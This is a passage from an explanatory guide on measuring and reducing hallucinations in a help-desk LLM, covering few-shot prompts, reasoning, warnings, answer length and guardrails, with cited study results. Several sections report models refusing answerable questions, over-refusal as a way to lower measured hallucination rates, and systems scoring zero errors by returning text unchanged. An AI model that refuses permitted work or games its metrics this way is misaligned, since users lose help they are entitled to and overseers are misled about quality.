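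The help-desk team could separate them by drawing several sets of examples at random from a suitable pool and running each set on the same 50 questions. Suppose the prompt gives 43 hallucination-free answers without examples, and 42, 43, 45, 46 and 49 with five different sets. The average gain is two answers, but a team that tried only one set could report anything from a loss of one to a gain of six.

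### Ten small models and 716 requests

*How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) tested examples and step-by-step reasoning, separately and together, on a network management task. An operator might ask for a service to run at the edge of the network on a node (one of its computers) with at least four processor cores. The model receives the request with a snapshot of six nodes and must return a list of exact requirements.

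Of the 716 requests, 521 were valid. The other 195 were ambiguous, contradictory, malformed or impossible to support, and the correct response to each was an empty list. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained any requirement or value that neither the request nor the snapshot supported, such as a location the operator never named. Small slips, such as a wrong last digit, counted as ordinary mistakes.

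Ten open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters answered every request under four prompts. The first contained only instructions, and the others added three examples, an instruction to reason step by step, or both. All four stated the same rules, including the rule about empty lists, so any gain from the examples can't be due to new rules. The examples also shared no values with the real snapshot, so the models couldn't have copied answers from them.

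| Change to the prompt | Models with a lower hallucination rate, of 10 |
|---|---|
| Add examples, without reasoning | 8 |
| Add reasoning, without examples | 10 |
| Add reasoning, with examples already present | 9 |

With both additions, Gemma-4-E4B hallucinated in 0.8% of its responses and Qwen3.5-4B in 1.3%, or about six and nine responses out of 716. These were the lowest rates among the 40 combinations of model and prompt. The average rate over the four prompts was 8.0% for the two Qwen3.5 models and 61.0% for the two Llama 3 models.

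The accuracy scores show which models had the most to gain. The F1 score below covers only valid requests. It combines the share of required settings the model found with the share of its settings that were exactly right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Instructions only | With examples | With reasoning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.918 | 0.910 | 0.892 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.921 | 0.922 | 0.942 | 0.930 |
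| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.591 | 0.602 | 0.850 | 0.886 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.726 | 0.872 | 0.883 | 0.943 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.408 | 0.714 | 0.479 | 0.847 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.889 | 0.917 | 0.896 | 0.920 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 0.248 | 0.651 | 0.269 | 0.522 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 0.764 | 0.855 | 0.776 | 0.867 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.114 | 0.440 | 0.101 | 0.470 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.448 | 0.749 | 0.433 | 0.756 |
| Average | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0.652 | 0.807 |

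Examples alone raised the average score by 0.16, reasoning alone raised it by 0.05, and the two together raised it by 0.20. The two effects were nearly additive on average, but they differed greatly between models. Adding reasoning to the examples lowered Granite-4.1-3B's score from 0.651 to 0.522. Reasoning raised Ministral-3-3B's score almost twice as much when the prompt included the examples as when it didn't. The Qwen3.5 models already scored above 0.9 with instructions alone, and adding only the examples barely changed their scores.

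These F1 scores differ from hallucination rates because they also drop when a model leaves out a requirement. An empty list or a refusal never counts as hallucinated, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing valid requests. Ahmed and colleagues counted these needless refusals too. Without reasoning, no model refused a valid request, and with reasoning the highest rate was 6.9%, so needless refusals can't explain most of the improvement.

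Correct refusals probably explain part of the gain. With both examples and reasoning added, all ten models rejected a larger share of invalid requests. Twelve requests demanded placement at the edge and in the cloud at once. No model rejected any of them with instructions alone, but the best configuration, which used both examples and reasoning, rejected ten. One of the three examples showed a contradictory request, so replacing it with an ordinary one and rerunning the test would show how much of the gain came from demonstrating a refusal.

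The rates near 1% also depend heavily on the labels. A program applied fixed rules to the valid requests, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 helped write the specifications for judging the invalid ones. A human checked 250 labels and agreed with 93%. With its best prompt, Gemma-4-E4B returned an imperfect list for 63 valid requests. If 7% of the labels on those lists were wrong, about four responses would be mislabelled, compared with about six labelled as hallucinated.

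Examples also made the models less sensitive to wording. When the researchers rephrased the requests, the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models rejected fewer invalid ones in 15 of 16 configurations. Their rejection rates fell by 8.7 to 18.8 percentage points with instructions alone, and by 4.4 to 11.4 points with examples for three of the four models. The fourth, Gemma-4-E2B, rejected almost no invalid requests even before the rephrasing when it had examples but no reasoning.

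Ahmed and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting by default and reasoning only where it improves results, because reasoning used 3.5 to 7.1 times as much energy per request in the families they measured. That is reasonable advice for small models on similar tasks. But the study used only one set of examples and one snapshot, so it doesn't show how much the effect varies with other examples or networks.

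### Copying from the last example

The clearest evidence that few-shot examples can do harm comes from a model that labels images. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) measured how often models repeated the most recent example's label (the copy rate). For Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model sorting images into four categories, the copy rate rose from 0 without examples to 0.83 with one example, and accuracy fell to 0.43. With more examples, the copy rate dropped to about 0.35 to 0.42, and accuracy partly recovered to between 0.44 and 0.61.

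A control with shuffled examples helped to identify the cause. The models that copied gave about the same results with shuffled examples as with standard ones, which suggests that they did not use the content of the examples. Other models responded to the content. In one test, a model labelled an obvious square as a circle because "circle" was the label of the last example.

A help desk's assistant has a harder task and probably a stronger model, so these figures are a poor guide to how often it would copy from its examples. The team can easily check this. If the last example links to the refund page, for instance, they can count how many answers to unrelated questions also link there, then move that example to the top of the prompt and count again. A big change would mean that the order of the examples matters more than it should.

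Examples can also do harm if they contain errors. In the regression experiment on "3+2=", wrong sums hurt more than correct sums helped. Similarly, an old help-desk example that promises a 30-day return period could keep causing wrong answers after the company changes the limit to 14 days, even if the search finds the new notice.

### Rules that help one task and hurt another

General advice, such as a list of rules for good answers, can also make a model's answers worse. Commey tested five prompts on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small, old models. The baseline contained the task and a minimal system prompt. The other four added a short reminder to follow instructions, generic rules after the user's request, a full "improved" system prompt, or general guidance written to avoid conflicting with the task's requirements.

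Each of the three tasks had 30 cases. The extraction task required the model to return data as JSON. The document task required it to answer from supplied passages, with citations. The format task tested whether it followed instructions such as giving a set number of bullet points.

| Cases passed, of 30 | Baseline | Short reminder | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
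|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, documents | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, format | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, documents | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, format | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The same generic rules raised Qwen 2.5's extraction score by 18 cases and lowered its score on documents by 17, from 26 to 9. That fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. Given the totals, at most 21 cases regressed and four recovered, and even that split gives an exact McNemar p-value below 0.001. The fall from 26 to 16 with the full system prompt is also significant at the 5% level for every split consistent with the totals.

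The evidence for Llama 3 is much weaker. Commey counts its drop from 19 to 16 among the declines, but a net loss of three gives a p-value of at least 0.25. The gain from 19 to 22 under the generic rules is equally uncertain. Commey also ran each of the 30 cases only once, and the cases are not fully independent because some were generated from templates.

None of these scores is a hallucination rate. An answer in the document task passes if it contains the required citation marker and certain expected words, so a fully supported answer fails if it lacks the marker, and an answer with an invented extra sentence passes if it meets both requirements. Under the generic rules, Qwen 2.5 may have invented more or just stopped citing its sources properly. Commey therefore calls the checks proxies and says proving faithfulness would require human labels or a validated judge.

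The extraction baseline was low for a similar reason. Llama 3 often surrounded its JSON with explanations or formatting marks, which the strict check rejected. Going from 0 to 28 is a large gain for a program that has to read the output, but it shows that the model learned the format, not that it copied the data more accurately.

### One line of warning

A study at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested what happens when the user's question contains the error. Researchers wrote patient scenarios, each with one invented disease, symptom or test, and gave them to language models with and without a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the study, which was published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025 as "Large Language Models Demonstrate Widespread Hallucinations for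 Clinical Decision Support".

*AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (Medical Economics, 2025) gives the figures for six models and 300 scenarios. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025).

| Model | No warning | With a warning | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, average | 66% | 44% | 22 |
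| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 57 |

In the first result, the average rate fell by a third and GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half. One of the researchers described this as "cutting those errors nearly in half", which overstates the average drop. Lowering the temperature made no real difference.

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without a warning in the prompt, but much better than GPT-4o with one, so a team's choice between them would depend on whether its test prompt included a warning. If the help desk updates its model, an instruction that did little for the old model may do a lot for the new one, or the reverse.

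These reductions may be somewhat less impressive than they look because of the definition of hallucination. A response counted as hallucinated if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It counted as clean if it expressed uncertainty, flagged a possible error or didn't mention the detail. A model could therefore pass by giving a vaguer answer that never told the doctor about the error.

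All 300 test scenarios contained a false detail, so the caution was also relevant to every one. Most details in real questions are true, and a model that has learned to distrust its input may doubt those too. Pairing each invented term with a real but rare one would show how often this happens.

Other tests show that models can be too cautious. Hintsanen's abstention instruction eliminated hallucinations for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, but each model then declined one of the ten answerable questions. With so few questions, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a more extreme case from the HalluLens benchmark. In one task, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted, but it refused 56.77% of the answerable questions.

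A larger trial of reminders avoided some of these problems by offering fixed choices. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Mount Sinai-led test in which 20 open-weight models received unsafe clinical instructions and chose between harmful and safe actions. Short reminders to verify the request or refer it to someone else reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, with a fall in 19 of the 20 models. Shorter or vaguer wording can't explain this result, because the models wrote no free text to score. But the trial measured obedience to unsafe instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about hallucination. Its results also varied between runs, and in about one in five sets of ten repeated runs, the model's choice changed category at least once.

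### More reasoning in stronger models

An instruction to reason step by step helped the small models in Ahmed and colleagues' study, but stronger models may not benefit in the same way. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated worlds whose true state is known, varied how much two larger models reasoned before answering.

GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every reasoning level, including none. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 7.2% without reasoning and 8.1% at the maximum level. On questions about cause and effect, its rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. The experiment changed the models' reasoning setting, not the wording of a prompt, so it doesn't rule out gains from better instructions or examples. It suggests, though, that the improvement a small model gets from "think step by step" is a poor predictor of the improvement in a large one, which may make fewer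 errors of the kind that reasoning can fix.

### Why shorter answers look more accurate

Models get a larger share of their claims wrong when they write longer responses. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) asked models for biographies of different lengths and measured the share of correct claims. That share fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. For descriptions of other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

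If a 100-word biography contains 10 claims and a 500-word one contains 50, the average number of false claims rises from 0.55 to 4.75, which is almost nine times as many errors in a text five times as long.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) estimated that, in one set of long factual answers from Qwen3-32B, the share of unsupported claims rose from about 11% at the start to about 28% at the end. Early errors seem to lead to later ones. In Qwen3-8B, a claim was 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was. Few-shot examples that lead a model to stop sooner could therefore lower even the claim-level rate without making its first few sentences any more accurate.

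Some scoring methods exaggerate the benefit of short answers. ROUGE-L measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and researchers often label answers that score below 0.3 as hallucinated. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answers longer than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. If five short examples teach a model to answer in the style of the reference, its measured hallucination rate can fall even if it still makes the same errors. The paper suggests that some of the apparent improvement from few-shot prompts comes from better format matching.

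Wrong answers still tended to be longer than right ones when an LLM judge labelled the answers in the same study, so length isn't purely a measurement problem. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one was longer about two times out of three. Length alone detected errors almost as well as some elaborate methods, but this doesn't mean that shortening a wrong answer would make it right.

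### Adjusting for the number of claims

The help-desk team can estimate how much of a gain shorter answers could explain by applying the earlier sentence arithmetic to claims. If each of $m$ claims has an independent probability $q$ of being unsupported, the answer-level rate is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^m.$$

In the bridging run without examples, 7 of 50 answers (14%) contained a hallucination. If those answers averaged four claims each, solving the formula with $P = 0.14$ and $m = 4$ gives $q = 3.7\%$. If the examples shorten answers to three claims but leave $q$ unchanged, the expected rate is $1-0.963^3 = 10.7\%$. The team observed 10% with the examples, so shorter answers could account for about 3.3 points of the 4-point drop.

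Counting claims directly is better than relying on this formula, because errors cluster. Suppose reviewers find 8 unsupported claims out of 200 without examples in the prompt and 6 out of 150 with them. The number of unsupported claims falls by a quarter, but the rate is 4% in both runs.

A regression can make the same adjustment when answers vary a lot in length. With $h_i$ for the number of unsupported claims in answer $i$, $m_i$ for its total number of claims, and $E_i$ equal to 1 if the prompt contained examples, the model is

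$$\log \text{E}[h_i] = \log m_i+\beta_0+\beta_E E_i+u_q.$$

The term $\log m_i$ has a fixed coefficient of 1, so the other terms describe the rate per claim. As before, $u_q$ allows for some questions being harder than others. The quantity $e^{\beta_E}$ is the rate per claim with examples divided by the rate without them. In the example with 200 and 150 claims, it would be about 1, meaning no change in reliability.

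Even this doesn't remove all of the effect of length if later claims are less reliable than earlier ones. The team can check by comparing only the first two or three claims of each answer. It can also add a word limit to the prompt without examples and compare answers of similar length. It should measure the answers' actual length, because the models in *The Illusion of Progress* often didn't follow instructions to be brief.

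Chakrabarti used a simpler check on an experimental text-generation method that reduced the share of unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. The method changed the length of responses by about 0.5% and the number of claims by at most about 10%, far too little to explain the reduction. If the help desk's examples produced a similar drop in unsupported claims with almost no change in length, the team wouldn't need a regression to rule out shorter answers as the cause.

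Whether to adjust for answer length depends on the question. The adjusted figure shows whether individual claims became more reliable, and the unadjusted one shows whether customers receive fewer hallucinated answers. Here the examples cause the shorter answers, so length is a mediator, a step between cause and effect. A shorter answer with fewer errors is a real improvement if customers still get everything they need. Length is a confounder only if something else, such as the provider's model update, changed it at the same time.

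The team also has to count omissions to check that customers still get what they need. Suppose the documents limit refunds to 14 days, first purchases, and the original card. The reply "Refunds may be available in some cases" contains no hallucination but leaves out all three conditions.

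## How much does a guardrail add, and what does it cost?

In the help desk's last bridging run, the guardrail raised the number of hallucination-free answers from 45 to 47. But a guardrail can also block good answers, and doing so doesn't lower the help desk's score because the team counts refusals as hallucination-free.

### From draft to delivered answer

Before the customer sees the model's draft, the guardrail checks it and usually gives it a risk score. If the score is below a threshold, the customer gets the draft. Otherwise the guardrail can show a fixed message, delete or replace the doubtful sentences, or send the draft back to the model for another attempt.

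| Kind of guardrail | What it does at the help desk | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source-support check | A classifier or LLM looks for a passage that supports each claim | Passes anything that an outdated page supports |
| Rule-based validator | Code checks that every price, date and size in the draft also appears in the passages | Rejects "a hundred gigabytes" when the page has "100 GB" |
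| Agreement between samples | The model answers several times, and the guardrail blocks the draft if the answers differ | Passes an error that the model makes every time |
| Second-model review with retry | Another model criticises the draft, and the first model rewrites it | Can turn a correct claim into a wrong one |

The application should log every draft and final answer, along with the passages, the risk score and any retries. Final answers alone don't show whether a refusal replaced a hallucination or a good answer. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, points out that the block rate doesn't show this either, because estimating false blocks requires examples with known labels. Reviewers therefore need to label random samples of both blocked and delivered drafts. The stored risk scores also let the team work out, without rerunning the model, what a different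 threshold would have done.

### The help desk's four blocked answers

Suppose reviewers label all 50 drafts from the run and compare them with the guardrail's decisions.

| | Drafts | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 2 | 43 |
| Hallucinated | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 4 | 46 |

The team's count of 47 includes 43 clean answers and four refusals. With the guardrail, customers received two fewer hallucinated answers and two fewer clean ones. The hallucination rate per delivered answer fell from 10% to 6.5% (3 of 46). If the updated model refused nothing in the first bridging run, it also gave customers 43 clean answers in that run, before the team added the examples or the guardrail.

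The same accounting works for any guardrail that turns blocked drafts into refusals. Let $h$ be the share of drafts with a hallucination, $s$ the catch rate (the share of hallucinated drafts blocked) and $f$ the false-block rate (the share of clean drafts blocked). If the model itself never declines, then:

$$\text{clean answers delivered per question} = (1-f)(1-h)$$

$$\text{hallucinations per answer delivered} = \frac{(1-s)h}{(1-s)h+(1-f)(1-h)}$$

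$$\text{hallucination-free score} = 1-(1-s)h$$

The false-block rate doesn't appear in the last formula, so blocking good answers can never lower the team's score.

Whether the guardrail is worth having depends on the penalty for a hallucinated answer. At a penalty of $L$ points, it helps when

$$L > \frac{f(1-h)}{s\,h}.$$

For the help desk, the right side is 1, because the guardrail blocks one clean answer for every hallucinated one. At a penalty of 3, the guardrail raises the score from 45 − 15 = 30 points to 43 − 9 = 34. But it becomes less useful as the assistant improves. If only 2% of drafts contained a hallucination, it would catch 8 in every 1,000 drafts and block about 44 clean ones, so $L$ would have to exceed 5.4 for the guardrail to raise the score.

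These estimates are rough. The 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate, based on only five hallucinated drafts, is 12% to 77%. The interval for the false-block rate, based on 45 clean drafts, is 1% to 15%. A useful estimate of the catch rate requires many more hallucinated drafts than a good assistant produces in 50 questions.

### Testing a guardrail as a classifier

In OpenAI's early tutorial *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024), GPT-4o wrote five customer-service policies and ten short dialogues for each as test cases, and labelled whether the assistant's last reply in each dialogue followed the policy. GPT-4o also acted as the guardrail, scoring every sentence of that reply on factual accuracy, relevance, policy compliance and coherence. A sentence had to meet all four criteria to pass.

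The guardrail's prompt included two few-shot examples about returning a shirt, one with a correct offer of a refund and one with a wrongful refusal. The tutorial reports precision of 0.97 and recall of 1.00, and concludes that the guardrail can accurately identify hallucinations.

Its code, however, treats accurate replies as the positive class. The recall of 1.00 therefore means that the guardrail passed every sentence from an accurate reply, so its false-block rate was zero. The precision means that 97% of the sentences it passed came from accurate replies. The catch rate can't be calculated from these two scores alone. If 95 of 100 sentences came from accurate replies, a guardrail that caught only two of the other five would get the same scores. If 60 did, it would get them by catching 38 of the other 40.

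The tutorial presents few-shot examples as a way to improve the guardrail but reports no run without them. A team can measure their effect by running the guardrail with and without them on the same stored drafts and comparing the catch rate and the false-block rate. The drafts should come from the real assistant, since *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found that detectors did far better on HaluEval's artificially produced hallucinations than on natural ones. OpenAI's test was probably even easier, because GPT-4o had seen the same two shirt examples when it wrote the dialogues.

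### Moving the threshold

On a graph with the false-block rate on the horizontal axis and the catch rate on the vertical axis, a guardrail's curve runs from the bottom left, where it blocks nothing, to the top right, where it blocks everything. As the threshold becomes stricter, a good guardrail's curve rises steeply at first because the drafts it rates riskiest are mostly hallucinated. The curve then flattens, and each further catch requires blocking more good answers.

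*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) measured part of such a curve using RAGTruth, a public collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. An LLM estimated the probability that the source supported each of 6,921 claims, all from answers that another detector had already flagged. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

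| Flag a claim if its probability of support is below | Unsupported claims caught, of 1,206 | Supported claims flagged, of 5,715 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 952 (79%) | 1,098 (19%) |
| 0.50 | 1,035 (86%) | 1,549 (27%) |
| 0.90 | 1,098 (91%) | 2,217 (39%) |

Moving the threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 caught 146 more unsupported claims and flagged 1,119 more supported ones, nearly eight for each extra catch.

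When the error rate is high, a stricter threshold can block many more wrong answers than right ones. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) tested a rule for deciding when Llama 3.1 8B should answer. Tightening the rule lowered the share of questions answered from 84.0% to 74.3%, and the error rate among those answers from 27.1% to 21.0%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 23 to 16, while right answers fell only from 61 to 59.

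The threshold also has to suit the team's own documents. *RAGScope* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier on features such as how many of an answer's words appear in its source. The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.879 when its training and test data came from the same six sources, but averaged 0.466 on sources left out of training. Training it on 100 labelled answers from the new source raised the average to 0.675.

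### Measured catch rates and delays

Several research groups have tested guardrail-style checks on the same 2,700 RAGTruth answers, of which 943 (34.9%) contain a hallucination. Mulakkayala and colleagues' first detector, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, caught 740 of the 943 (78%) and wrongly flagged 176 of the 1,757 clean answers (10%). These results come from the best of five training runs, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

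In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a separate model read the passages, question and answer, then trained a simple classifier on that model's internal activations. They also tested LettuceDetect, a classifier that marks unsupported words. The table combines their results with those of Liu, Chen and colleagues, who also tested HHEM, the small classifier from the earlier comparison of judges.

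| Check | AUROC | Delay per answer |
|---|---|---|
| RAGScope's word-overlap classifier | 0.798 | 6 ms on a CPU |
| HHEM | 0.655 | 223 ms on a CPU |
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.864 | 81 ms on a GPU |
| Grounding Probe, largest | 0.894 | 198 ms on a GPU |
| LettuceDetect and Grounding Probe combined | 0.924 | at least 198 ms on a GPU |

Some of these scores overstate how well the checks detect hallucinations, because the set mixes three tasks with very different hallucination rates, from 18% for answering questions to 64% for describing data. A check can score well on the whole set partly by recognising the task. Within individual tasks, RAGScope's classifier averaged only 0.706. If it accepted the half of all answers that it rated least risky, 14.1% of the accepted answers would be hallucinated. Under the same policy on data descriptions alone, that share would be 53.6%.

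Rathmayr and colleagues also found that their probe did much worse on text from two models that hallucinated in about 10% of answers, the same rate as the help desk's drafts. Its F1 at the standard threshold was about 0.40 on that text, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 on the whole set.

LLM judges can be more accurate than simpler checks, but slower. In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), a check based on embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers, wrongly flagged every faithful answer in HaluEval. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, flagged 7% (95% interval 3.4% to 13.7%). *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) measured delays of about 1.5 to 5.9 seconds for LLM judges. Those judges looked for malicious prompts, so the delays are only a guide for hallucination checks. Two extra seconds might be acceptable for a help desk but probably not for a voice assistant.

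Checking whether repeated samples agree is expensive and doesn't work very well for document-based answers. The samples can agree on a wrong answer if the model misreads a passage the same way each time. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on responses from four models, with five extra responses to each prompt for the methods that needed them. On RAGTruth prompts, the three methods that compared only the wording or meaning of the responses had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.71.

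Rule-based validators are fast but often too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of software that scores models' answers during training, cites a rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives (correct answers it rejected) and no false positives on a mathematics test. Differences in notation and formatting commonly cause false negatives. A help desk's validator could reject correct prices and dates for the same reason.

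### Deleting, rewriting and trying again

Editing a flagged draft can save some of the good content that blocking would lose. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways of repairing the 916 answers their first detector flagged. Deleting unsupported claims kept 64% of the text and cut the share of answers judged hallucinated by 39 percentage points. Rewriting the claims kept 80% of the text and cut the share by 28 points. Replacing them with text from the source reduced the share by an amount between those two.

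With two other LLM judges, the methods ranked in the same order, but deletion's gain was 26 points with one and 4 with the other. All three judges also labeled most of the clean answers as hallucinated, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The repairs changed 83.5% of the 176 clean answers that the detector had wrongly flagged.

With retries, the application generates new drafts until the guardrail accepts one. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives formulas for this. If every attempt is independent and equally likely to be wrong, retries don't change the share of accepted drafts that contain a hallucination, which is 6.5% for the help desk. The average number of drafts per question is one divided by the share accepted, or $1/0.92 \approx 1.09$. For 50 questions, customers would get about 46.7 clean answers and 3.3 hallucinated ones, instead of 43 clean answers, 3 hallucinated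 ones and 4 refusals.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose the model always gets a certain question wrong, and each check has a separate 40% chance of catching the error. A wrong answer then gets past the guardrail 60% of the time with one attempt, and $1-0.4^3 \approx 94\%$ of the time with up to three. The team should therefore limit retries and log every rejected draft.

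*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) examined how a system with retries fails. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from European treatment guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rejected claims up to three times. Running four search setups three times each produced 1,920 final answers.

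They then reviewed all 606 rejections from the first round of checking. Only 284 (47%) were real hallucinations. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the rest matched another source or a different version of the guidelines. Some wrongful rejections led GPT-5.4 to replace a correct claim with a wrong one. In the final answers, the checker still rejected 49 claims that were real errors, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them (35%).

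The checker was also inconsistent. The audit found 59 distinct hallucinated claims, and a single run caught 36% to 41% of them, depending on the search setup. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%. A different reviewing model may also help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one of those reviews with one by another model raised this to 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the advantage may come from a better reviewer rather than a different one.

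### Zero by construction

A guardrail's results look best when its own detector also measures them. *Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026) provides an unusually clear example. It studied models that rewrite résumés to suit a job advertisement, a task that can lead a model to add skills the candidate never had. The test used 25 fictional résumés, listing 42 jobs in total, and five job descriptions designed to make the model invent things.

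The defence had five layers. The prompt contained rules against changing facts and a timeline of when the candidate held each job and when certain technologies appeared. After the model wrote a draft, a cloud check searched it for 257 cloud-computing services and restored the original text if the draft named a provider that the original didn't. Another check counted jobs and bullet points. Finally, a second model reviewed the result and could trigger a new attempt.

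Four automatic detectors counted the errors. The table shows the six configurations tested on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, at temperature 0.

| Configuration | Errors per résumé | Technology too new for the job | Wrong cloud provider | Lost bullet points | Changed employer or title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.48 | 7 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt rules only | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
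| Prompt rules and timeline | 0.12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same plus cloud check | 0.08 | 1 | 0* | 1 | 0 |
| The same plus bullet count | 0.16 | 1 | 0* | 0 | 3 |
| All five layers | 0.12 | 1 | 0* | 0 | 2 |

The zeros with an asterisk were certain before the experiment began, because the cloud check and the cloud detector use the same function. The check removes everything the detector could count, and both would miss a service that isn't on the list of 257. Indukuri and Agrawal acknowledge this and don't count those zeros as independent evidence. The help desk would have the same problem if its delivered answers were scored with the guardrail's own detector, which would flag none of the 46 even though three contain hallucinations.

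The zero for the prompt rules alone is different, because the cloud check was off and the detector could have found errors. The rules worked on these résumés. But 25 clean results are compatible with errors in up to 11% of résumés, and the detectors look for only a few kinds of error.

All five layers together did not do significantly better than the rules alone. The difference was three errors, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25). Two of the three were changes of job title, such as "Senior Data Analyst" to "Lead Data Analyst", which Indukuri and Agrawal consider probable false alarms. The rules left almost no errors for the other layers to catch, much as the abstention instruction left few for the gate in Hintsanen's crossed test.

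Indukuri and Agrawal also tested the full defence at higher temperatures and on two other models.

| Model and temperature | Errors per résumé, no defence | Errors per résumé, all layers | Technology too new, no defence | Technology too new, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, 0 | 2.48 | 0.12 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, 0.3 | 2.12 | 0.16 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, 0.7 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 8 | 2 |
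| GPT-4.1-nano, 1.0 | 1.80 | 0.24 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 0 | 5.36 | 0.04 | 20 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0 | 4.44 | 0.12 | 19 | 1 |

The total falls by 87% to 99%, but most of the errors removed are cloud terms, whose count had to reach zero because a guardrail layer removes the same terms the detector looks for. The last two columns are better evidence because no layer removes exactly what they count. They fall by 50% to 95%.

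Indukuri and Agrawal conclude that prompt rules are enough for a capable model at low temperature, but that weaker models and higher temperatures also need the other layers. They may be right, but they never tested the rules alone on another model or at another temperature. The rise from one outdated-technology error to four happened with all five layers on, and is small enough that it could be due to chance.

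The study also doesn't report how often the cloud check restored the original text. Restoring a passage removes any new errors, but it also removes any improvement for the candidate, so a system could score zero errors by returning every résumé unchanged.

### An independent judge

An independent judge uses a different method from the guardrail and labels both drafts and delivered answers without access to the guardrail's decisions. Using a different model only partly achieves this independence, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *MAM-AI* (2026), a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, a specialised detector flagged many refusals and omissions as hallucinations. Only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct, depending on the configuration. GPT-5, from a different model family, then checked every flagged answer. This second check removes false alarms but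 can't find hallucinations that the detector missed.

Human review of accepted answers can find errors that the checker misses. Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 32 of their 1,920 final answers (1.7%), but that count covers only claims the system's own checker still rejected. A doctor also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing any model's verdict, and found five wrong. The sample deliberately included extra claims that a second model had disputed. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 450 of 14,274. That is roughly one wrong claim for every four answers.

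Three of the 11 disputed claims in the doctor's sample were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. A help-desk team with little time for review could use the same design, checking every delivered answer that a second model disputes and a random sample of the rest. The team would then weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all delivered answers.

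## Does the gain hold on new questions and after release?

Suppose the help-desk team tried ten sets of few-shot examples on its 50 questions, read the failures after each run and kept the set that scored best. That score is probably too high, for two reasons. First, the team may have copied answers into the prompt while fixing failures. An example stating that the premium plan includes 100 GB fixes the evaluation question about premium storage but doesn't help with anything else. Second, even if nobody copied an answer, picking the highest of ten scores favors sets that got lucky on these 50 questions, an effect known as the winner's curse.

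### The luckiest of ten prompts

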